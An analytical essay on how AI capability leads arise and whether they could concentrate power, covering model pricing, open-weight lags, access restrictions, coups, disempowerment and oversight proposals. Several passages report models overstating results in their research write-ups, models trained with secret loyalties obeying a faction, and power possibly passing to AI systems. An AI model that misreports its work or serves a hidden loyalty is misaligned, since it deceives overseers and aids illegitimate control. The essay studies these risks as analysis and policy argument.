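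Prices are also falling. *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reports Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5.1 cost about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical work, and Fable 5.2 is cheaper still. Open-weight models also put pressure on prices, because any company with suitable hardware can run them and sell access. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model in September 2026 was three points behind the leader on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much.

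Heavy use of AI is still far too expensive for most people in poor countries. Imas cites a calculation that ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's plan for heavy users, would cost someone in a low-income country 38.6 months of income, presumably for a year's subscription. If so, a year's subscription would cost more than a year's income even at half the price.

### How long the best model stays ahead

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point lead was equal to about four months of progress. But the lead lasted only about a week, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 by 17 November.

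Rivals may need less than four months to close a lead equal to four months of progress, because they are already developing their next models. The conversion from points to months is also rough. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models corresponded to about four months. At that rate, 5 points would equal about two and a half months. The scores are uncertain too. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 158, with a plausible range of 155 to 166.

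The leading model overall may not be the best for a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra led the index, it scored 164 for software engineering, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. Kan and colleagues later ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a range of professional tasks but found it weak at software engineering. The best model for a mathematician and the best model for a programmer could therefore come from different companies.

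A lead on the index also doesn't mean that a model can do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both leaders and four other models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows roughly how long a capability takes to reach people whom no company can cut off. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score on an index. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

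By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so the longer lag doesn't mean Kimi had become worse. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a user who could not or would not use a Chinese model had to wait about three months longer.

Other tests suggest longer lags. Mozilla compared the longest tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models. Since that length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, the open-weight ones were about 4.4 months behind. The length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued.

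That forecast looks optimistic, because Epoch AI's estimates of the lag have not shrunk. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap was once much wider. SemiAnalysis's *Are open models catching up?* reports that Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored only about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute had put that lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* found lags of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a test they have seen, so the private tests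 may be a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

Running the largest open-weight models still takes expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The lag may therefore be closer to a year than to three months for someone who can't pay for a subscription or can't send confidential files to an AI company.

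### Models that only some people can use

These estimates compare models that the public can use, but some people get stronger models sooner. Before releasing its new models in November, Anthropic used them to help its own engineers complete software migrations that it says would otherwise have been infeasible, while its competitors' engineers had no access to them. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score with private models before they released anything, so open-weight models are probably further behind the laboratories' private models than behind their public ones.

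A laboratory can also share an unreleased model with a chosen outsider. The startup Physical Superintelligence used one from Anthropic to prove a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the startup's system had the proof by the third day. Other researchers might have been just as able to find the proof, but they did not have the model.

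Some released models also have restrictions. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. An accountant would probably never notice the difference, but a security company that Anthropic accepts could have an advantage that a rejected competitor can't buy. Anthropic has good reason to restrict Mythos, because some people would use a model without those safeguards to attack others.

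Users may not know when a restriction affects them. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* describes a design of this kind, which Anthropic changed in June 2026 after admitting that it had made the wrong trade-off. Anthropic apologised and began to block certain requests openly or send them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user who doesn't know about a restriction may blame her own prompt for a poor answer, or wrongly conclude that nobody else can get a better one.

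Governments can remove access too. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Towards AI, citing WIRED, reports that the National Security Agency had concluded that people could remove some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work without any trick. The models returned on 1 July, and The AI Daily Brief's *Fable is Back* reports that they had new guardrails.

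The withdrawal took the models from all ordinary customers at once, so none of them gained an advantage over another. But companies that had built their work around Fable fell behind competitors that used GPT-5.5, at least until they could switch. A staggered release does give some customers an advantage over others. When OpenAI first limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, the customers it chose could use the model before their competitors. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reports that OpenAI then released it in three versions, the strongest of which beat Fable on some tests.

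Both restrictions ended within weeks. A government or laboratory that wanted to keep a model exclusive for longer would also have to stop other laboratories from releasing one as good. Open-weight models make exclusivity even harder to maintain, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### When a few months matter

A four-month lead matters much more if the contest happens only once than if it is repeated for years. Suppose one person in the ten-person contest with a fixed prize gets AI four months before the others, and it doubles her weight. If the only contest falls within those months, her expected prize rises from 10 to 18.2, a gain of 82 per cent. If there is a contest every month for five years, she gains 8.2 in each of the first four and nothing afterwards. That adds about 33 to the 600 she could have expected over the five years without AI,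 a gain of 5.5 per cent.

University admissions resemble a single contest. An applicant with a better AI tutor in the months before the exam may win a place that she keeps for years, even if everyone has the same tutor by the time she arrives. Bidding for freelance jobs every week is closer to a repeated contest. A freelancer with better AI may win a few extra jobs at first, but her advantage fades as her rivals start using the same model, except to the extent that the reviews and customers she gained help her win more work.

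The quantum proof was also a single contest, since only one team can be the first to prove a theorem. A competitor who gets the same model four months later can't claim the credit. Only the credit is positional, since every researcher can use the theorem.

A lead doesn't fade over repeated contests if the same person always gets the next model first. Suppose a new model arrives every four months, each gives its first user the same advantage, and the same contestant always has it four months early. She then gains 8.2 in every monthly contest, or about 490 over five years. Her rivals get each capability within four months, but they never catch up because she has the next model by then. Gaps in skill that come from practice may shrink as others learn, but a laboratory's staff and customers with large budgets can get every new model first.

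Such a lead stops mattering for a task once older models do it well. Mozilla found that either an open-weight or a closed model would do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A four-month lead matters little for writing cover letters when everyone's model writes excellent ones, but it can matter a great deal in research, where the next problem is often just beyond what models from a few months earlier could solve.

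Acting first can also matter more than having the best model. In one study that Epoch AI lists, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model months behind the leading models at hacking, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker only needs to act before the update reaches users. Defenders with early access to stronger models could find and fix more flaws before attackers get similar tools, as long as users install the fixes in time.

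### Programmes that widen access

Open-weight models let governments and communities provide AI where companies see little profit. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. In New Zealand, a broadcaster builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, offline and without a subscription. One farmer's healthy crop usually doesn't harm her neighbours, so most of this benefit is probably absolute rather than positional, although a larger harvest could lower the price they all get.

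Making AI available doesn't ensure that people use it, as the trials of optional reading tutors showed. Microsoft had a similar problem when it introduced its Copilot assistant in one of its divisions. Imas reports that use rose sharply, then collapsed because employees had no protected time to learn, and recovered only after managers changed their approach.

Some workers get more support for using AI than others. In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Imas describes, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. Where leaders supported its use, 82 per cent of employees used AI regularly, compared with 41 per cent elsewhere. Only a quarter of front-line employees had that support. These figures have the same weakness as the Danish ones, since companies with enthusiastic staff may also have more supportive leaders.

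Evidence on other kinds of training suggests that individual managers influence how many of their staff take part. A study of a carmaker, a restaurant chain and a retailer found that when a manager whose teams did a lot of training took over a team that had done little, participation rose within weeks. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found training particularly effective at narrowing the gap in AI use between men and women. The Danish experiment found that telling people how much time they could save changed nothing, so an employer that wants more of its staff to use AI would probably do better to give them a course and a few free hours.

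Some of the benefit a worker gets from such a course may be positional, such as a promotion that would otherwise have gone to a colleague. An employer with many offices could measure the positional part by copying the design of the French job-counselling experiment.

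## When an advantage turns into concentrated power

Most advantages from AI fall well short of power concentration, which requires lasting control over people who haven't consented to it. A worker who wins a promotion after an AI course may earn more and manage a small team, but her staff can look for other jobs and her employer can reverse the promotion. Four conditions help to show whether a particular advantage could concentrate power.

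1. It is exclusive, so rivals can't buy, build or copy anything nearly as good.
2. It lasts long enough for its holder to do something with it that rivals can't undo.
3. Its holder can reinvest it, because the money, data or research it brings in makes the next advantage larger.
4. Its holder can convert it into control over others who can't readily refuse.

Conversion is the only condition that every case has to meet in full. A company that meets the other three but not this one can become very rich without gaining concentrated power. A group that uses AI to seize a government needs its lead only until it takes power, and doesn't have to reinvest anything. But a firm whose lead grows through ordinary business usually needs all four, so a close rival or an independent regulator may be enough to stop it.

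### Reinvestment against copying

Suppose a leading firm has a capability of 110 and a follower has 100. The leader uses its better AI to grow by 20 per cent a year, while the follower grows by 15 per cent. After a year they have 132 and 115, and the gap has risen from 10 to 17. If the follower then closes half the gap by copying the leader, it reaches 123.5 and the gap shrinks to 8.5.

| Year | Leader | Follower without copying | Gap | Follower that copies half the gap each year | Gap |
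|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 132 | 115 | 17 | 123.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 274 | 201 | 73 | 262 | 11 |
| 10 | 681 | 405 | 277 | 654 | 27 |

Without copying, the follower drops from 91 per cent of the leader's capability to 59 per cent in ten years, and it keeps falling. With copying, the gap eventually grows in absolute terms because both firms are getting bigger, but it settles at 4 per cent of the leader's capability. If c is the share of the gap that the follower closes each year, then

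long-run gap = 0.05(1 − c) ÷ [1.2 − 1.15(1 − c)]

as a fraction of the leader's capability. It comes to 27 per cent if the follower copies a tenth of the gap each year and 11 per cent if it copies a quarter. Even fairly slow copying therefore stops the leader from running away.

The leader pulls ahead in this example because its lead raises its growth rate. If both firms grew by 20 per cent, the leader would stay 10 per cent ahead. The leader's investment also has to be profitable. A firm that spends heavily on AI that customers don't want may grow more slowly than a follower that waits and buys the same capability later for less. Weak returns are a real possibility, since most executives in the survey of four rich countries saw no effect of AI on their firms' productivity.

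### Where the profits go

Copying also affects who keeps the gain. Suppose AI cuts the cost of processing an insurance claim from $10 to $6. If only one processing firm has the AI, it can charge just under $10 and keep almost $4 a claim. If a second firm gets equally good AI, each can win the other's customers by charging a little less, and the price falls towards $6. The customers then get most of the $4, and neither firm has much to reinvest.

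But a firm can profit from AI that everyone has if it owns something else that its rivals lack. Besides AI, a firm needs things such as data, computing power, customers and distribution, which economists call complementary assets. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) presents a model in which AI evens out what workers produce while profits move to the owners of these assets.

In the model, AI adds the same amount to every worker's output on a task, which narrows skill gaps and gives employers less reason to pay extra for skill. Firms with more complementary assets get more out of AI, so their profits grow more. They share some of the extra profit with their own staff (rent-sharing), so pay gaps between firms widen even as those among colleagues narrow.

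The model has two regimes. In one, the narrowing within firms is larger and AI reduces inequality. In the other, the widening between firms is larger and AI increases it. Three things determine which regime applies:

- **How much AI's output depends on a firm's assets.** With Chen and Meng's figures, a firm with ten times the assets and the same staff produced about 1.4 times as much before AI. If AI output rises with the square root of assets, such a firm gets 3.2 times as much from AI as a small one, and the gap between them widens. If AI is a commodity that works almost as well for a small firm, it might get only 1.1 times as much, and AI brings the firms closer together.
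- **How much profit firms share with their staff.** More sharing makes pay less equal, because only people who work at the most profitable firms benefit. At the model's main settings, inequality starts to rise once a firm with 10 per cent more profit pays about 1.7 per cent more.
- **How concentrated the assets are.** In an economy where a few firms own nearly all of them, AI always does more to increase inequality than in one where ownership is spread more widely.

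These results come from a calibrated model, meaning that Chen and Meng chose its numbers to match published studies. They have not found that AI has raised inequality. At the main settings, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rises by only 0.005, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.015 to a rise of 0.026. The 0.005 rise is itself one of the six figures they fitted the model to, and when they left it out, the coefficient fell by 0.009. They say the model explains a mechanism and does not settle which regime the economy is in.

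The model also counts only differences in pay and omits the profits that owners keep, which matter for power. When Chen and Meng vary only rent-sharing, inequality falls most if firms share nothing with their staff, but the owners would then have all the extra profit to spend on lobbying or buying competitors. Power could therefore become more concentrated even in an economy in the equalising regime.

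In Chen and Meng's model, doubling a firm's assets raises its profit by about 24 per cent before AI and 64 per cent with it. Even with AI, a firm with twice the assets earns about 18 per cent less per unit of assets, so it grows more slowly in proportion to its size. Reinvestment would make a lead self-reinforcing only if doubling the assets more than doubled the profit, which corresponds to a value above 1 on the measure Chen and Meng use. The measure is 0.72, but its plausible range runs from 0.62 to 1.85, so a self-reinforcing lead remains possible.

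Chen and Meng's formula implies that AI would raise the threshold if it made labour less important in production, although they suggest that this could also push the economy across it. If labour's weight fell from 0.55 to 0.45, the weight on assets would have to exceed 0.55 for a lead to reinforce itself, compared with 0.45 now. In this model, automation would therefore have to make assets much more productive, as well as replace workers, before large firms pulled further and further ahead of small ones.

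### Large firms, AI suppliers and secure workers

The evidence on large firms fits the concentrating regime but doesn't establish it. Chen and Meng cite Babina and colleagues, who found that firms that adopted AI had 12 to 18 per cent more revenue, and Zolas and colleagues, who found that large firms were the main adopters. Autor and colleagues found that the four largest firms' share of sales rose by 3 to 7 percentage points in industries that now use AI intensively. These studies mostly cover years before ChatGPT, and growing firms may have adopted AI because they could afford to. Chen and Meng also studied 635 American occupations between 2019 and 2023, and found no clear link between exposure to AI and changes in pay differences once they allowed for broad occupational groups. They argue that such data can't test the model, because an occupation contains many different tasks.

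The cost of computing power keeps the number of leading AI suppliers small. The top five laboratories spent more than $10 billion on it in 2024, according to Chen and Meng. But a market with five suppliers is very different from a monopoly. The best public model recently kept its lead for about a week, open-weight models follow within months, and prices are falling. No supplier has an exclusive product for long, at least among the models it sells.

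A supplier may still have some power over customers who have built their work around its model and can't switch quickly. A government can also control suppliers more easily when there are few of them. In June, the US government had to deal with only one company to cut off every customer from Anthropic's two best models.

Individuals can also reinvest an advantage by using spare time and money to learn. *The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (Hidalgo-Pérez, 2026) models this with "positional capital", the time, savings and job security that a worker can rely on while adapting to AI. Hidalgo-Pérez points out that this is unrelated to Hirsch's positional goods. In the model, a secure worker can spend up to half her working time learning, and an insecure one only 8 per cent.

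AI helps only workers who know enough to catch its mistakes. An expert with time to study stays above that level of knowledge, while an insecure beginner never reaches it. In the simulation, the expert group's real pay rises by 13.5 per cent within a decade and the vulnerable group's falls by 28.7 per cent, so the ratio of expert to vulnerable pay rises from 1.33 to 2.12.

This is also a calibrated simulation, but it starts from nearly the opposite assumption to Chen and Meng's. They let AI add the same amount to everyone's output, while Hidalgo-Pérez makes its benefit depend on expertise. Workplace studies have found both patterns, so neither model reliably describes the whole economy. Hidalgo-Pérez also assumes that AI's work gets harder to check as AI improves. If better models make fewer mistakes or catch more of their own, beginners would need less knowledge to benefit. Even if his forecast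 proved right, earning twice as much as a colleague doesn't give an expert authority over that colleague.

### When rulers need fewer people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Suppose an unlawful order needs 50 officers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that all of them obey. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five officers, the chance is 59 per cent. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, and a plot can survive a few refusals, but an abuse of power is generally easier when it needs fewer people.

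*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally, even when their orders are illegal. Someone who helps train a model could give it a secret loyalty, which would spread as governments and armies adopted the model. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is very good at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and strategy.

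Of the ways AI could concentrate power, only sole access requires a technical lead. A head of government could seize power by staffing the security services with AI that obeys no one else, even if that AI is no better than what other people have. Close competition between laboratories does much to prevent a monopoly but offers little protection against such a coup. Nobody has carried one out, and the argument depends on AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, but it is a reason not to assume that falling prices will keep AI from concentrating power.

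In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how power could concentrate more slowly, without anyone plotting to seize it. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in charge by voting them out or rebelling. If AI did nearly all the work, a government would no longer need educated, healthy workers for tax revenue, so it would have less reason to fund schools and hospitals.

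Drago and Laine compare this with countries that depend on oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had natural-resource income slightly above $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who explain such differences partly by how threatened rulers feel.

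Norway did much better than either. Its government already answered to voters when the country found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. If AI follows the same pattern, the institutions a country has before the money arrives will matter a great deal. In Oman, people gained enormously from the oil but still could not remove their ruler, so a government can share wealth widely while keeping power to itself.

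*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from taxes to the security forces and the law. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a mutiny. Judges and clerks use discretion when they apply rules. Automated forces and automated legal decisions would remove these checks, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. Firms and governments would adopt the technology one step at a time because those that didn't would fall behind.

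Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay prosperous while losing influence. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the United States economy for a century. Suppose an economy starts with that share, then grows from 100 to 400 while the share falls to 20 per cent. Total wages rise from 60 to 80, so workers are a third richer, but they direct a much smaller share of spending and so have less say in what the economy produces. In the absolute form, people could no longer afford necessities such as land and energy, because AI-run businesses would outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues add that power might end up with AI systems themselves rather than with any group of people.

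These arguments depend on AI replacing most human labour. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption. The objection is fair because mass job losses could provoke strikes, new laws or a slump in demand, any of which might slow the process. So far, Danish records show no effect of AI on pay, and few governments could manage without taxes on workers.

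Drago and Laine suggest tracking corporate taxes as a share of government revenue to see whether this is changing. In 2022 the share averaged 11.5 per cent in rich countries. A rise towards the share that Norway gets from oil (about 30 per cent) or that Saudi Arabia does (75 per cent) would suggest that governments were coming to depend more on companies than on citizens. The warning would be imperfect, because a country can also raise corporate taxes to spend more on its people.

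### Rivalry between states

Competition with other countries gives governments a reason to automate even if they would prefer not to. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence, administration and economic planning to lose ground to states that hand more of this work to AI.

A simple payoff shows when this becomes an arms race:

payoff = own capability − w × rival's capability

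The weight w is how much a state minds its rival's strength. Suppose an AI programme adds 10 to a state's capability and has drawbacks worth 4, including the risk of accidents from moving fast. Before subtracting these drawbacks, a state gains 10 if it builds alone and 10 − 10w if both build, so the positional share is w. The table gives one state's change in payoff after subtracting them.

| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
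|---|---|---|
| Build (w = 0.3) | 6 | 3 |
| Don't build (w = 0.3) | 0 | −3 |
| Build (w = 0.8) | 6 | −2 |
| Don't build (w = 0.8) | 0 | −8 |

Each state gains 6 by building, whatever its rival does, so both build. This leaves both better off than if neither had built when the weight is 0.3, but worse off when it is 0.8. The change comes at 0.6, where the harm from the rival's programme equals a state's net gain from its own. Above that level, both would benefit from an agreement not to build, but each would still gain 6 by cheating, so they would need a way to check on each other.

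The weight depends on what the AI is for. It should be close to zero for a model that finds tumours, and could be negative, since one country's medical discoveries help patients in others. It is high for AI that guides missiles or breaks into networks. A general-purpose model can do all of these, which makes agreements hard to write. A ban on building the model would also prevent the medical benefits, and a ban on military uses alone would be hard to verify.

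In this payoff, being twice as far ahead is worth exactly twice as much. A lead of a few months between states looks more likely to win influence than outright control, though some people fear that a large enough lead would be worth far more because it would let one state dictate terms to all the others. The early nuclear era offers some support for this view of short leads. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe in those years. The comparison is far from exact, because AI could affect more kinds of activity than nuclear weapons did. A nuclear-armed country could also threaten to retaliate against a rival with much better AI, and the rival would have to be very confident that it could stop every missile to ignore the threat.

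Rivalry between countries can concentrate power within them even when neither gains an advantage over the other. A government that automates its army to keep up with a rival also gets an army that is less likely to disobey it. If the rival automates too, the military advantage may cancel out, but the government keeps its new power over its own citizens.

### AI that does AI research

A laboratory could reinvest its lead unusually directly if its AI helped to build better AI. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits how fast they progress. The leader in the reinvestment example would then grow by more than 20 per cent a year, and its growth rate would rise each year as its AI improved.

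Anthropic's recent figures suggest that AI already does much of the work of developing AI. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an October securities filing, the company said that Claude had written over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

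None of these figures measures how much faster the research is going. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, a project would finish in 74 per cent of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. Writing more code may add even less, since other developers with AI tools wrote many times more code but released only slightly more software. METR (2026) also cautions that AI's contributions to research are hard to compare with people's, and that successes are more likely to be reported than failures.

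Choosing what to try next is probably harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic tested Claude on this at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice was at least as good as a human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

Results from outside tests of whole research projects are less impressive. Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2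 per cent, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully match it.

Epoch AI's result concerns a single invention, and a model might do better on another. But Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a wider test with a similar outcome. Five models had 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine-learning research challenges, and all fell short of the target.

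The company's figures and the outside tests are compatible. A model can lead a quarter of a laboratory's projects and still fail to invent a new method, if many of those projects involve tuning, testing and fixing things that people already understand. AI probably speeds up Anthropic's research, but there is no good evidence yet that it can keep a lead growing without people. That could change quickly, given how far Claude's share rose in six months.

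Even if AI research becomes fully automated, the leading firm may not pull far ahead, because its rivals would be automating their research too, with models only a few months older. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that progress might still have to wait for computing power or for data from real-world experiments. If computing power is the limit, the advantage goes to the firm with the most chips, which may not be the firm with the best model.

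Faster progress would nevertheless make a short lead more valuable. At the recent pace, a four-month lead amounts to about 5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If automation doubled the pace for everyone, the same lead would be about 9 points. Followers would still be four months behind, but the leader would have a larger advantage in capability. Outsiders could also find this lead hard to see if the leading laboratory kept its best models to itself.

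### Competition policy and outside oversight

Competition policy can make an advantage less exclusive and harder to reinvest. The 2023 US merger guidelines measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares. Five equal suppliers score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the score rises to 2,800. Under the guidelines, regulators presume a merger is harmful if it raises the score by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, so they would have good grounds to block this one. But market shares don't reflect a model that a laboratory uses only internally, and a large investor can gain influence over a laboratory without a merger.

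Regulators can also help followers catch up, for example by making it easier for customers to take their data to another supplier. In the reinvestment example, if a follower copies a quarter of the gap each year instead of a tenth, the long-run gap falls from 27 to 11 per cent. But a firm that expects others to copy everything has less reason to invest, and some of what they copy could be dangerous.

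Chen and Meng's model supports spreading ownership of complementary assets more widely and encouraging open-weight AI, because both weaken the concentrating effect. Limiting what AI can do would be worse, because weaker workers would lose its help while ownership of the assets stayed the same. The model leaves out the policies' effects on new firms and innovation, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effects it includes than to whether a policy is worthwhile overall.

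Competition policy is much less useful when the government itself is the threat. In that case, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build rules into their models against helping with a coup, and that the models be inspected for secret loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no single group has them alone. Drago and Laine would strengthen democratic institutions and favour AI that makes people more productive over AI that replaces them. They would also improve defences against AI disasters, partly because people often cite the fear of a disaster to argue for putting one authority in charge.

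Sharing access conflicts with restricting it for safety. A laboratory that gives its best hacking model to everyone helps criminals, while one that gives it to a single agency creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Giving it to several bodies that answer to different people, such as a legislature, the courts and an independent safety institute, reduces both risks, although each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model.

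A pause in developing the most advanced AI, which Anthropic wants the world to have as an option, would also affect who leads. Followers could catch up if only the leading laboratories had to stop, but if everybody stopped, the firm with the best unreleased model would stay ahead until the pause ended.

Outsiders can't judge any of this without knowing what happens inside AI labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is led by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents.

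This would reveal far more than a published benchmark, but evaluators invited by a company may hesitate to embarrass it. They would be more independent if the law gave them a right of entry, let them publish without the company's approval and protected them from dismissal. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may come to need AI to understand what other AI is doing, so evaluators should also have models from a different supplier. If a government uses the same AI to run its police or army, opposition parties and judges also need access to the evaluators' findings.
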